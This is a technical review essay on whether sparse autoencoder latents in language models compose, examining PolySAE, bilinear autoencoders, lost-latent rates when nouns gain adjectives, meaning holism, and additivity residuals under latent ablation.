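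Another possible cause is a constraint on the lists uᵢ. Each of the 768 positions in the lists has one value per latent, and training keeps the 768 vectors formed by these values at right angles to one another. On GPT-2 Small, adding this constraint raised the score from 75.0 to 77.9. No experiment tested a decoder with the constraint but no product terms, so how much the products themselves contribute is unknown.

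Reconstruction error was about the same for both kinds of autoencoder. To two decimal places, it was higher with PolySAE in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. Koromilas and colleagues count this as a success because the product terms do no harm. But PolySAE can represent anything the ordinary decoder can, so if activation vectors contained many products that sums miss, adding the products should have lowered the error. The ordinary autoencoders may have used dedicated latents for those combinations, but in that case reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer products.

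### Interaction strength and co-occurrence

The product terms would be uninteresting if they only recorded which latents often fire together. To check, Koromilas and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on a million web texts. The correlation between Bᵢⱼ and the number of tokens on which both latents fired was only 0.06. For the ordinary autoencoder, the correlation between the covariance of the two latents' strengths and the same kind of count was 0.82. The lay summary of *PolySAE* describes the learned combinations as "genuine compositions" that go beyond statistical coincidence.

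The correlation of 0.82 is unsurprising, because covariance tends to rise with the number of tokens on which two latents fire together. Covariance is the average of zᵢzⱼ minus the product of the averages of zᵢ and zⱼ, and zᵢzⱼ is zero on every token where the latents don't fire together. Bᵢⱼ, by contrast, uses only the decoder's weights. A fairer baseline would also come from weights, such as the similarity of decoder directions in the ordinary autoencoder. The covariance of PolySAE's own latents would be another useful comparison, and might well correlate with the counts just as strongly.

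The correlation of 0.06 between interaction strengths and raw counts shows that the strengths don't copy the counts. It doesn't show that they capture composition, since random strengths would also have a correlation of about zero. The strengths could still follow a measure that corrects for how common each latent is, such as phi.

Koromilas and colleagues are particularly interested in pairs of latents that interact strongly but rarely fire together. But training constrains these pairs least, because a pair's product affects the error only on tokens where both latents fire. The strength of such an interaction may be mostly a by-product of the numbers learned to model the two latents' interactions with other latents.

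### Ratings from an AI judge

To see how many interactions make sense, Koromilas and colleagues took the 10,000 latents with the most total activity. Of the roughly 50 million pairs these form, about 292,000 had more than a negligible interaction strength. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 70,000 of these pairs, with the tokens that most activate each latent and sentences in which both fire. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each sentence matched the concept that the pair implies. The researchers count the 8,550 pairs that scored above 0.9, or 12% of those rated, as compositional concepts that PolySAE adds to its single latents.

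Nothing in this procedure would expose a wrong rating. In the standard test by Karvonen and colleagues, the judge uses a description of a latent to predict which of 14 text sequences activate it, and ten of the 14 are random. PolySAE's judge makes no such prediction and sees only sentences in which both latents fire, so a sentence about coffee and stars will tend to match "coffee and star" whether or not the decoder multiplies the two latents. Rating pairs that fire together but have almost no interaction strength would show how much of the 12% comes from firing together alone.

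Even a predictive test may not be enough. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores whether they are trained on real language models or on networks with random weights.

The examples also need careful interpretation. In the Starbucks example, the preceding text is about espresso, and the word itself begins with "Star". The company is named after a character in *Moby-Dick*, so "star" contributes spelling, not meaning. Another example combines "black", "Americans" and "people" for the phrase "Black Americans", which seems to need only a sum of those features, as a red circle does.

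### Steering with the sum of two directions

The remaining evidence comes from changing the model's activations. Koromilas and colleagues chose 27 concepts from their examples and wrote 12 prompts for each. They added the decoder directions of a concept's two latents to GPT-2 Small's activation vectors and recorded how highly the model ranked the target word. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" led the model to complete a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", while adding those of the corresponding latents from an ordinary autoencoder led to "Trans Mountain pipeline".

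PolySAE's directions improved the target's rank on 230 of the 324 prompts and worsened it on three. When the results are averaged by concept, PolySAE's directions did better than the ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of the 27 concepts. This comparison favours PolySAE somewhat, because the concepts came from its strongest examples.

The researchers added only dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of the two ordinary decoder directions, so the experiment doesn't test the direction for the product. If anything, the result counts slightly against the need for a product, because the sum was enough to move the model towards the combined concept. A direct test would add the product's direction and compare its effect with that of another direction of the same length, such as the product direction for an unrelated pair.

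### Claflin's separate pathway

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that an activation vector contains information about both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis".

Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a second pathway that reads the latents and corrects the reconstruction. Part of this pathway is linear. The other part gives each latent a list of 300 numbers and uses the identity

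Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢaⱼ = ½[(Σᵢ aᵢ)² − Σᵢ aᵢ²]

to add up the products of all pairs, where aᵢ is a latent's strength times one of its numbers. Subtracting the squares leaves only products of different latents, which PolySAE's decoder does not ensure. Further layers then turn the 300 totals into a correction. They can also mix pairs into larger groups, so it is hard to tell which latents are responsible for an effect.

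When Claflin trained the pathway on the errors of a finished autoencoder, the error fell by 23%. Training the pathway and the autoencoder together reduced it by 41% compared with an ordinary autoencoder. Most of the improvement came from the linear part, which supplied 95.5% of the correction in the first version. Claflin also replaced the activation vectors with reconstructions from the jointly trained version and measured how much the model's predictions differed from the originals. The linear part alone reduced this difference by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%.

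Adding the products to the linear part improved the predictions by about one percentage point. The linear part is not evidence of interaction, because adding two weighted sums of the same latents gives another weighted sum, which an ordinary decoder could in principle learn.

Claflin's intervention is closer to what is needed than PolySAE's because it changes the new pathway directly. Claflin trained a second autoencoder on that pathway and selected the latent whose response differed most across formal emotional, formal neutral, casual emotional and casual neutral text. Fixing this latent at various strengths changed the model's scores for words such as "therefore", "devastated", "yeah" and "totally". The effect on casual emotional words was not the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (p = 0.027). Changing the linear part produced no such interaction.

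This is one latent out of 7,500, and the statistical evidence is modest. The interaction is also between kinds of output word, so it doesn't show that the network multiplies a formality feature by an emotion feature when both are present in a text. Claflin found the pathway's latents hard to interpret because the tokens that activated them most were mainly punctuation marks and words like "that".

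### Products of the vector's own entries

Bilinear autoencoders put the multiplication in the encoder. In the version by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, the strength of each latent is the product of two weighted sums of the activation vector's entries:

zᵢ = (lᵢ·x)(rᵢ·x)

If x is (3, 2), and lᵢ picks out the first entry and rᵢ the second, the latent's strength is 3 × 2 = 6. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the grid of all pairwise products of x's entries, here 9, 6, 6 and 4, instead of x itself. Its latents therefore describe which entries vary together, whereas PolySAE multiplies latents that the encoder has already found. For a vector with 768 entries, the grid has about 590,000 entries, but Dooms and Gauderis rewrote the reconstruction error so that they never have to compute the whole grid.

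The main advantage of these autoencoders is that a single combined latent can cover a circle, such as the one for weekdays, because a sum of two squares, (v·x)² + (w·x)², has the same value all the way around a circle. Bhalla and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders spread such shapes over many latents. The researchers can also work out a latent's shape from its weights, without running any text through the model.

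In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) compared three versions on a small Qwen 3.5 model. Latents that combined several squares reconstructed the grid better than latents with only one, and latents without this restriction did best. One latent was positive for "for instance" and "for example" and negative for other uses of "for". Individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50% when the researchers changed just the sparsity penalty, so a single latent is a poor candidate for a basic unit of the network. The space that all the latents covered together agreed by over 90% for similar penalties. The researchers leave to future work experiments that remove latents from the model.

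The grid can also be computed for any vector. The grid for (3, 2) contains a 6 whether or not the network ever multiplies 3 by 2. Reconstructing the grid well is therefore not evidence of what the network computes.

### Evidence that the model computes a product

Later layers of the model take the activation vector as input, not the latents, so a product of latents affects them only if the vector contains that product. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) note in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that polynomial autoencoders describe only reconstruction, and that finding how the effects of latents combine in the rest of the model requires measuring its output.

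A simple probe can detect "a and b" even if the vector contains no product of the two features. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1 and have their own directions. A linear probe can then detect "a and b" by checking whether a + b exceeds 1.5. No threshold on a weighted sum of a and b can detect "exactly one of a and b". That feature equals a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe can read it if the vector also has a direction for ab. Probing for "star or coffee but not both" would therefore be a better test for a product than probing for "star and coffee".

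Even then, the product could be a side effect of other useful computation, as the Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses. One commenter on the post describes how this could happen. If some neurons respond to both a and b, and b already brings them near their maximum, a can increase their activation only slightly. The output for a then depends on b, even though the combination serves no purpose in the network.

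Starbucks is a weak test case for PolySAE because the example treats the whole word as a single token. The network starts with a vector for that token and could store the brand there without multiplying anything. "Genetically-modified" is more promising because the token "mod" is ambiguous on its own, and "genetic" has to come from earlier in the text. If the model computes a product, the pair's direction should appear only after a layer has combined the two features. It should grow with the product of their strengths and disappear when researchers block either feature. Removing it while keeping the two features' own directions should make the model worse at predicting what follows.

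Claflin would need to vary the two concepts separately in the text and show that the nonlinear part predicts the vectors for the combination after the linear part has been fitted as well as possible. The effect should also hold for many pairs of concepts.

Bilinear autoencoders first need to learn the same latents in repeated training runs. Researchers could then compare those latents with the network's weights. Many recent language models have gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. A latent whose lᵢ and rᵢ match the two sets of weights of such a neuron would describe a multiplication that the model performs. GPT-2 has no gated layers, so any product there would have to come from attention or from several ordinary neurons that together approximate it.

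## What happens to the active latents when a noun gains an adjective

Researchers can also test for composition by changing one word at a time and recording which latents turn on and off. Bolik and colleagues did this to test union consistency, the property that the latents for "yellow shovel" are the latents for "yellow" combined with those for "shovel". They tested it first on artificial data and then in language models.

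### A check on artificial data

The artificial vectors were sums of known feature directions, and each direction was present in 20% of samples, independently of the others. The researchers gave each trained autoencoder two features separately and then together. They compared the latents active on the pair with the expected set, the union of those active on each feature alone.

In 50 dimensions with 10, 50 or 100 features, the Jaccard index between the expected and actual sets was typically between 0.8 and 1. When narrow autoencoders failed, they mostly lost expected latents and rarely added unexpected ones. In 1,000 dimensions, narrow autoencoders scored badly, but scores rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features. With 5,000 features, some autoencoders passed with fewer latents than features.

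A wide enough sparse autoencoder can therefore pass the test. But the artificial features were independent, so the data contained none of the implications between features that cause absorption. The vectors were also made by adding feature vectors, and a language model may not form its vector for "yellow shovel" that way.

### Lost latents

For language models, Bolik and colleagues chose 200 nouns and five adjectives for each, mostly for colour, size, condition and similar properties. They started with a prompt such as "This is a shovel" and added the adjectives one by one. They looked only at the noun's own tokens and calculated

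lost-latent rate = |F₀ \ Fₖ| / |F₀|

Here F₀ is the set of latents active on the bare noun, and Fₖ is the set active on the same noun after k adjectives. The numerator counts the latents in F₀ that are missing from Fₖ. If 80 latents are active on "shovel" and 24 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the rate is 30%.

The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and going from one adjective to five raised the rate by about 20 percentage points. The rate also rose with layer depth, levelling off at around 50% in the later layers when the noun had one adjective. The main plots are for Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but the pattern was similar in Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters and in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

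This measure covers half of the union test. It shows whether the noun's latents stay on, but not whether the new latents are those for "yellow", or whether the same ones appear for a yellow car. It also counts every latent equally, weak or strong. Suppose a latent fires only at a strength of 1 or more, and ten latents with perpendicular directions are active on a noun, three at 8 and seven at 1.2. If an adjective lowers all ten by 0.3, the seven weak ones turn off and the lost-latent rate is 70%, although the vector has moved by only 7% of its length.

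Vectors can be nearly additive even if the sets of active latents are unstable. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) combined 12 colours with 25 nouns and studied embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. For the Google and Mistral models, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was. Those vectors represent whole phrases, so the result may not carry over to the vector of a single noun inside a language model.

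### How much change to expect

Adding an adjective should sometimes turn off some of the noun's latents, even in a perfectly compositional code. *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (2017) distinguishes three classes of adjective. A phrase with an intersective adjective, such as "yellow shovel", covers whatever fits both words. A phrase with a subsective adjective covers some of the things the noun covers. A phrase with a privative adjective, such as "fake gun", covers things the noun does not. The noun's latents should stay active with the first two classes but not necessarily with the third. Even an ordinary adjective can cancel something the noun normally suggests. For example, a latent for "yellow" that fires on "banana" should turn off in "green banana".

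Other latents on a noun concern grammar. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) recovers a word's part of speech from the latents of Llama 3 8B, using a group of latents for each category. A latent for nouns that directly follow an article would correctly turn off on "shovel" when "This is a shovel" becomes "This is a yellow shovel". Repeating the experiment with "This is a particular shovel" would help separate such grammatical effects from the meaning of "yellow".

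Word order affects the lost-latent rate even more. These models compute each token's vector only from that token and earlier ones, so the latents on "shovel" are the same in "This is a shovel that is yellow" as in "This is a shovel". The lost-latent rate must therefore be zero, even though the sentence describes the same object as "This is a yellow shovel". A high rate shows that the model uses the preceding words when it processes the noun, as attention layers are designed to do.

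Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, provides a rough baseline for how much the active latents change when the meaning stays the same. He compared the latents active on the last token of 300 sentences and their variants in Gemma 3 27B. The last column estimates the share of latents that would be lost if the number of active latents stayed the same, which is (1 − J)/(1 + J) for a Jaccard index of J.

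| Comparison | Mean Jaccard index | Approximate share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script | 0.73 | 16% |
| English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 | 23% |
| English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 44% |
| English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 77% |

A loss of 20% is thus no larger than the loss from a paraphrase, but a loss of 50% is larger than the average loss from changing both language and wording. The comparison is loose because Karne used autoencoders with only 10 to 20 active latents per token and looked at the end of a whole sentence, not at a noun right after the changed word.

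### Where the lost latents were active

Bolik and colleagues next checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's processing of the longer phrase. They applied the autoencoder for the layer where the loss occurred to the activation vectors of all previous layers. In middle layers of the 270M model, about 60% of the lost latents had fired earlier, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in early and late layers.

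This is plausible, because the noun's vector contains no information about the adjective until an attention layer brings it in. Many of the noun's usual latents could fire at first and then turn off as attention adds the context. However, the method assumes that a latent means the same thing at layers its autoencoder was not trained on. Knowing how many of the surviving latents had fired earlier would also help show whether 60% is unusual.

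In the Gemma autoencoders, each latent has its own threshold θ and fires only if the number the encoder computes for it exceeds θ. The researchers called a lost latent "near zero" if this number was between −θ and θ, and "negative" if it was below −θ. Of the lost latents that had fired earlier, about 80% were near zero on the noun and few were negative. If a middle layer loses 40 of a noun's 100 latents, about 24 of the 40 will have fired earlier, and about 19 of those 24 will be near zero.

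Bolik and colleagues conclude that most of these latents are removed rather than pushed down by something opposing them. But the near-zero range extends up to the firing threshold, so it includes latents that dropped only slightly, to just below it. Reporting how far each latent fell would show how many were actually removed.

Mistral 7B was the main exception, as almost all such latents were classed as negative. Its autoencoders have no learned thresholds, so the researchers used a fixed value of 0.1. If the encoder's numbers typically vary by much more than that, nearly every inactive latent will count as negative. On GPT-2 Small, neither class included many of the lost latents. Its autoencoders allow only a fixed number of latents to fire, so a latent can be off while its number is well above zero.

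### Interference, absorption and later processing

Some of the noun's latents may turn off because interference from the adjective's directions pushes them below the threshold. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding the decoder directions of up to 2,000 randomly chosen latents to the noun's vector, with their sum scaled to the vector's length. When they used only positive strengths, the Gemma autoencoders lost latents at realistic rates in some early and middle layers. But real losses tend to grow with depth, and the simulated losses did not follow that trend. On GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the simulated losses were high even with negative strengths, while the real losses were similar across all models. The researchers conclude that interference may contribute to the losses but is not enough to explain them.

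However, adding a random vector of the same length as the original is a poor imitation of adding one adjective. A closer test would add only the directions of the latents that newly fire on "yellow shovel" and count how many of the noun's latents turn off.

Absorption could also explain why the noun's latents turn off. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, so if it were the main cause, they should lose clearly fewer latents than other types, but they did not. However, the Matryoshka autoencoders were all for Gemma and the other types were all for different models, so the comparison varied both the model and the autoencoder type. Training both types on the same model would test this better, as would applying a probe for "shovel" to the nouns whose latents had turned off.

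The third explanation is that the latents had already served their function in earlier layers and were no longer needed. This could apply only to latents that were active in those layers. It also doesn't explain why the same latents are still active at that layer when the noun has no adjective.

### Human categories and typical members

Bolik and colleagues also tested whether sets of active latents match human concepts. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) had combined three classic psychology studies into a dataset of 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Using the similarity of activation vectors in more than 40 models, Shani and colleagues recovered the categories fairly well, but the similarities correlated only weakly with the typicality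 ratings.

Bolik and colleagues repeated the analysis, measuring the similarity of two words by the Jaccard index of their active latents. They grouped the items by similarity and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows the score at each model's best layer and, for latents, with its best autoencoder.

| Model | Activation vectors | Sets of active latents |
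|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Overall, the latents recovered human categories no more reliably than the activation vectors they describe. They did slightly better on the three largest Gemma models, but there they had an advantage because the best of six autoencoders was used. Correlations with human typicality ratings were close to zero in most categories. Similarities between the latents correlated clearly with similarities between the activation vectors at the same layer.

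This result is weak evidence about composition, because the activation vectors also match the typicality ratings poorly. An autoencoder that describes a model accurately should reproduce the ways the model differs from people.

### Composition or holism

Philosophers have long argued about whether word meanings have parts. Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) contrasts it with atomism, which holds that each word has its meaning independently, and molecularism, which holds that a word's meaning depends on those of a few other words. For example, the meaning of "kill" may depend on the meanings of "cause" and "die".

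Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that language models embody a form of holism because they represent a word by its distribution relative to other words. A standard objection to holism is that any change to one word would change the meaning of all the others. They reply that meaning depends on the relative distances between words rather than their absolute positions, and that words in frequent and consistent use resist change.

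Sparse autoencoders suggest a rival picture, in which "king" is a combination of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that being able to rebuild a vector from latents does not make them parts of its meaning. If we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, we could reuse many columns to rebuild other words, but the columns would have no meaning.

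Grindrod's main example is the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim". In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, only four latents contribute noticeably. One fires on forms of "grow", one on words ending in "-ing", one on words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and one on verbs related to the body. Grindrod chose the example because it was unusually clean, but even here the first latent supplies most of the word's meaning, while the others reflect its form and role in the sentence.

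The example also helps explain why latents are lost. In "The company is growing", the latents for "myself" and for the body would probably be off. That would be a loss of 50%, although the core meaning of "growing" is much the same.

Grindrod adds a problem from Fodor. If "red" consists of "colour" and something else, that other part must already pick out red things, which makes "colour" redundant. He also notes that latents are often very specific, such as one for air conditioning systems, and that the largest autoencoders have far more latents than a language has words. He proposes treating features as additional points in the network of similarities that contains words. This requires features to be things that can be counted, so not every direction between two features can also be a feature.

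These arguments show that latents are poor candidates for basic meanings, but the network could still have more basic features that autoencoders fail to isolate. The similarity between "king" and "queen" doesn't settle whether these features exist, because the two would also be close together if both contained "royal".

Pelletier's *Holism and Compositionality* distinguishes two kinds of compositionality. In building-block compositionality, a whole contains only material from its parts. In functional compositionality, the meanings of the parts and how they combine determine the meaning of the whole, which can include new material or leave out some of the parts' material. A high lost-latent rate counts against only the building-block kind.

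A single phrase satisfies the functional version too easily, because a model computes the same vector every time it is given the same words in the same order. Researchers could test it more strictly by training a simple rule to predict a phrase's latents from those of its words, then applying the rule to word pairs it has not seen. Success on new pairs would favour composition, especially if "yellow" contributed similarly to the latents of "yellow shovel", "yellow car" and "yellow flower".

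Holism would gain support if no such rule worked but "shovel" stayed closer to "spade" than to "banana" whatever adjective came before it. Bolik and colleagues' results offer a hint of this kind of stability. Each layer has its own autoencoder with its own latents, yet the rankings of which words are most similar often agreed strongly between layers. This agreement could also arise if the words had stable parts that each autoencoder represents with different latents.

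## Removing or adding several features at once

The experiments with adjectives showed which latents turn on and off, but not whether the rest of the model uses them together. To test this, researchers remove latents from the activation vector or add them to it, and measure how the model's output changes.

### Why counts are not enough

Suppose latents A and B always fire together, each at strength 1, and the score for some next word is 2 higher whenever they do. Many rules fit these facts. In the table, a and b are the strengths of A and B. The interaction, as defined at the start, is g(both) − g(A) − g(B) + g(neither), where g is the output.

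| Rule for the score | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3a − b | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If A and B always fire together, ordinary text supplies only the "neither" and "both" columns, which are the same under all three rules. Researchers have to intervene to fill in the other two, for example by subtracting B's contribution from the vector on a token where both latents fire. If A and B sometimes fire separately, text supplies all four columns, but the tokens where only A fires may differ from the rest in many other ways. An intervention changes the chosen latents while keeping the token the same.

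Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved a general version of this for single interventions. If an intervention moves the vector in a direction in which natural vectors don't vary, no statistic computed from natural activations and outputs can determine the size of the effect, or even its sign. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that a statistical method had ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

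The model's gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the vector. Across four combinations of model and autoencoder, it correctly predicted whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where there was an effect, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. But gradients can't reveal interactions between latents, because the combined effect of very small changes is always the sum of their separate effects. Researchers have to remove latents together to see whether this also holds for larger changes.

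### The additivity residual

Ma and colleagues measure interaction among a whole set of latents. They keep some latents, remove the others, record the output, and repeat for many subsets. Then they fit an additive model of the output, with a constant and one fixed effect for each latent. The additivity residual is the share of the variance in the output that this model leaves unexplained. It is 0 if the effects add perfectly and 1 if the model explains nothing.

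Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two latents, 1 with either one, and 3 with both. The interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The four outputs have a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 1.19. The best additive model predicts −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75, so each prediction is off by 0.25. The residual is the mean squared error divided by the variance, 0.0625/1.19, or about 5%. With two latents, the residual always equals the squared interaction divided by 16 times the variance.

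| Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 100% |

The residual can therefore be small even when the interaction is substantial. In the second row, the joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects, yet the additive model explains 95% of the variance. In the third row, the output changes only if both latents are present, and the additive model still explains two-thirds of the variance.

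The gap can be wider with more latents. Suppose each of 16 latents raises a score by 1 on its own, and each of the 120 pairs adds another 0.1. All 16 together raise the score by 28 instead of 16, but the residual is only 0.6%. The residual is low because the additive model uses each latent's average effect across all subsets, which is 1.75 here, rather than its effect alone. A low residual therefore means that some set of fixed effects predicts the output well, but researchers may still get the wrong total if they measure each latent separately and add up the results.

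### Sixteen latents at a time

Ma and colleagues mainly studied Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, each at one fairly late layer. They tested six behaviours: repeating a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun in a biography, completing a factual statement, working out which of two people receives something, and comparing numbers. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest latents on one token and sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. They used 256 of these to fit their models and 128 to test them.

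To remove a latent, they subtracted its strength times its decoder direction from the activation vector. They left everything else in place, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Keeping all 16 latents therefore left the vector unchanged, and reconstruction errors could not affect the comparison.

With 1,000 prompts for each combination of model and behaviour, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. It was above zero in all 57 settings tested, which included other layers and four smaller models. This is unsurprising because the residual is zero only if the rest of the model acts as a linear function (plus a constant) on the tested vectors, or happens to produce additive outputs. The size of the residuals is more informative, and at the main layers an additive model explained at least 90% of the variance for a typical prompt.

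Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predictions further. Ma and colleagues compared the models by rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of subsets they had not used for fitting. The additive model already ranked these subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank fidelity of 0.978. Adding the pairs raised the average to 0.996, with an increase in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Pairs also worked better than an equal number of randomly chosen triples, so the improvement did not come merely from having more terms.

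Residuals were usually larger in earlier layers, ranging from 0.11 to 0.32 at the earliest layers tested. In GPT-2 Small, the residual for repeating a name fell from 0.30 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. How a set of latents interacts therefore depends on how much computation remains, and a low residual near the end of a model is weak evidence of how the same concepts combine in earlier layers.

### Rotating the latents

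Low residuals might occur because the rest of the model is nearly linear, in which case any way of dividing up the vector would give similar results. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the contributions of the 16 latents with 16 mixtures of them, chosen by a random rotation that leaves the total unchanged. The mixtures span the same subspace, and the rest of the model is the same.

An example with three latents shows how this can matter. Suppose each latent feeds its own neuron, which replaces negative inputs with zero, and the output is the sum of the three neurons. With every latent at strength 1, the output is simply the number of latents kept, so the effects add perfectly. Now divide the same total into three mixtures, with these strengths:

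| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Mixture 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Mixture 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| Mixtures 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first two mixtures now have an interaction of 2 − 4/3 − 4/3 + 0 = −2/3, although the network has not changed. The latents, rather than the mixtures, are the natural units in this network.

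In the real models, the latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. The table shows some of these comparisons, each based on 100 prompts.

| Model and behaviour | Latents | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Mistral-7B, pronouns | 0.024 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, repeating a name | 0.059 | 0.166 |
| Gemma-3 4B, facts | 0.056 | 0.094 |
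| Gemma-3 4B, who receives something | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

The subspace, the total contribution and the later layers were the same for latents and mixtures, so this result rules them out as complete explanations for the low residuals. It also rules out a difference in the overall size of the interventions, because removing latents moves the vector by the same mean squared distance as removing mixtures when each part has an even chance of being kept.

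The control doesn't rule out every alternative. Keeping only some of the mixtures can leave a latent at a negative strength or above its original strength, as in the example above, whereas removing whole latents never does. The mixtures may therefore have higher residuals partly because they push the model into more unusual states. A useful next test would compare latents with other divisions of the vector that keep every strength between zero and its original value. The advantage of latents also depends on the behaviour, since the gap almost disappeared in two of the 18 comparisons.

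Residuals fell towards later layers for the mixtures too, in eight of nine comparisons. This suggests that the fall is partly due to the shorter computation remaining after later layers, and not only to the autoencoders.

### Interactions without a joint mechanism

Language models repeatedly rescale the activation vector according to its size, and this alone can make two features interact, even if no component combines those two in particular. Suppose a vector has the entries (a, b, 1), where a and b are each 0 or 1, and the model divides it by its length before adding up the first two entries. The result is 0 with neither feature, 0.71 with either one, and 1.15 with both. The interaction is −0.26, because each feature makes the vector longer and so weakens the other. The negative bias in the network trained on word lists had a similar effect, though there it made "December" strengthen "Christmas".

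The size of an interaction also depends on how researchers measure the output. Suppose a model chooses between five answers: Abuja, Lagos, naira, Beijing and Paris. Latents for Nigeria add 5 to the scores of the first three, and latents for capital cities add 5 to those of Abuja, Beijing and Paris. Abuja then has a score of 10 with both groups, 5 with only one and 0 with neither, so the interaction is zero. But models convert scores into probabilities with a nonlinear formula. The probability of Abuja is 97% with both groups, 33% with only one and 20% with neither, which gives an interaction of 0.51. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues used scores or differences between scores, which avoids this effect.

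Interactions caused by smooth nonlinearities should shrink when the intervention is weaker. Removing only half of each latent's contribution roughly halves the individual effects and cuts the interactions to about a quarter, so the residual, which is based on squares, should also fall to about a quarter. Ma and colleagues found that this weaker intervention lowered the residual in eight of nine settings. Interactions may therefore be weaker in a model's ordinary operation than when researchers remove whole latents.

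### Unnatural states

Removing latents can also produce vectors that the model would never compute from real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. They also found that several common interventions on real models, including replacing a vector with an autoencoder's reconstruction, moved vectors away from their natural distribution.

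Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues constructed small examples in which such a pathway produced the output the intervention was meant to produce, so an intervention can seem to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal operation.

The problem of unnatural feature combinations is worst for the features that depend on each other most. If the Python feature implies the computer code feature, no natural token has the first without the second, but the interaction formula requires the model's output for that case. For two features that always occur together, both cases with only one feature are unnatural. A large interaction between them may describe how the model reacts to impossible inputs.

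Researchers can check how far an intervention moves the vector. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models state their confidence in an answer, the altered vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths were within 10% of the originals. As a control, the study also inserted vectors at the next token, where the original vectors were about as similar to the inserted ones. The insertion recovered 24% of the change in confidence at the token of interest but had no useful effect at the next token. A general disturbance would probably have had an effect at both tokens. A similar control for interactions between latents would be to remove other pairs that change the vector by the same amount.

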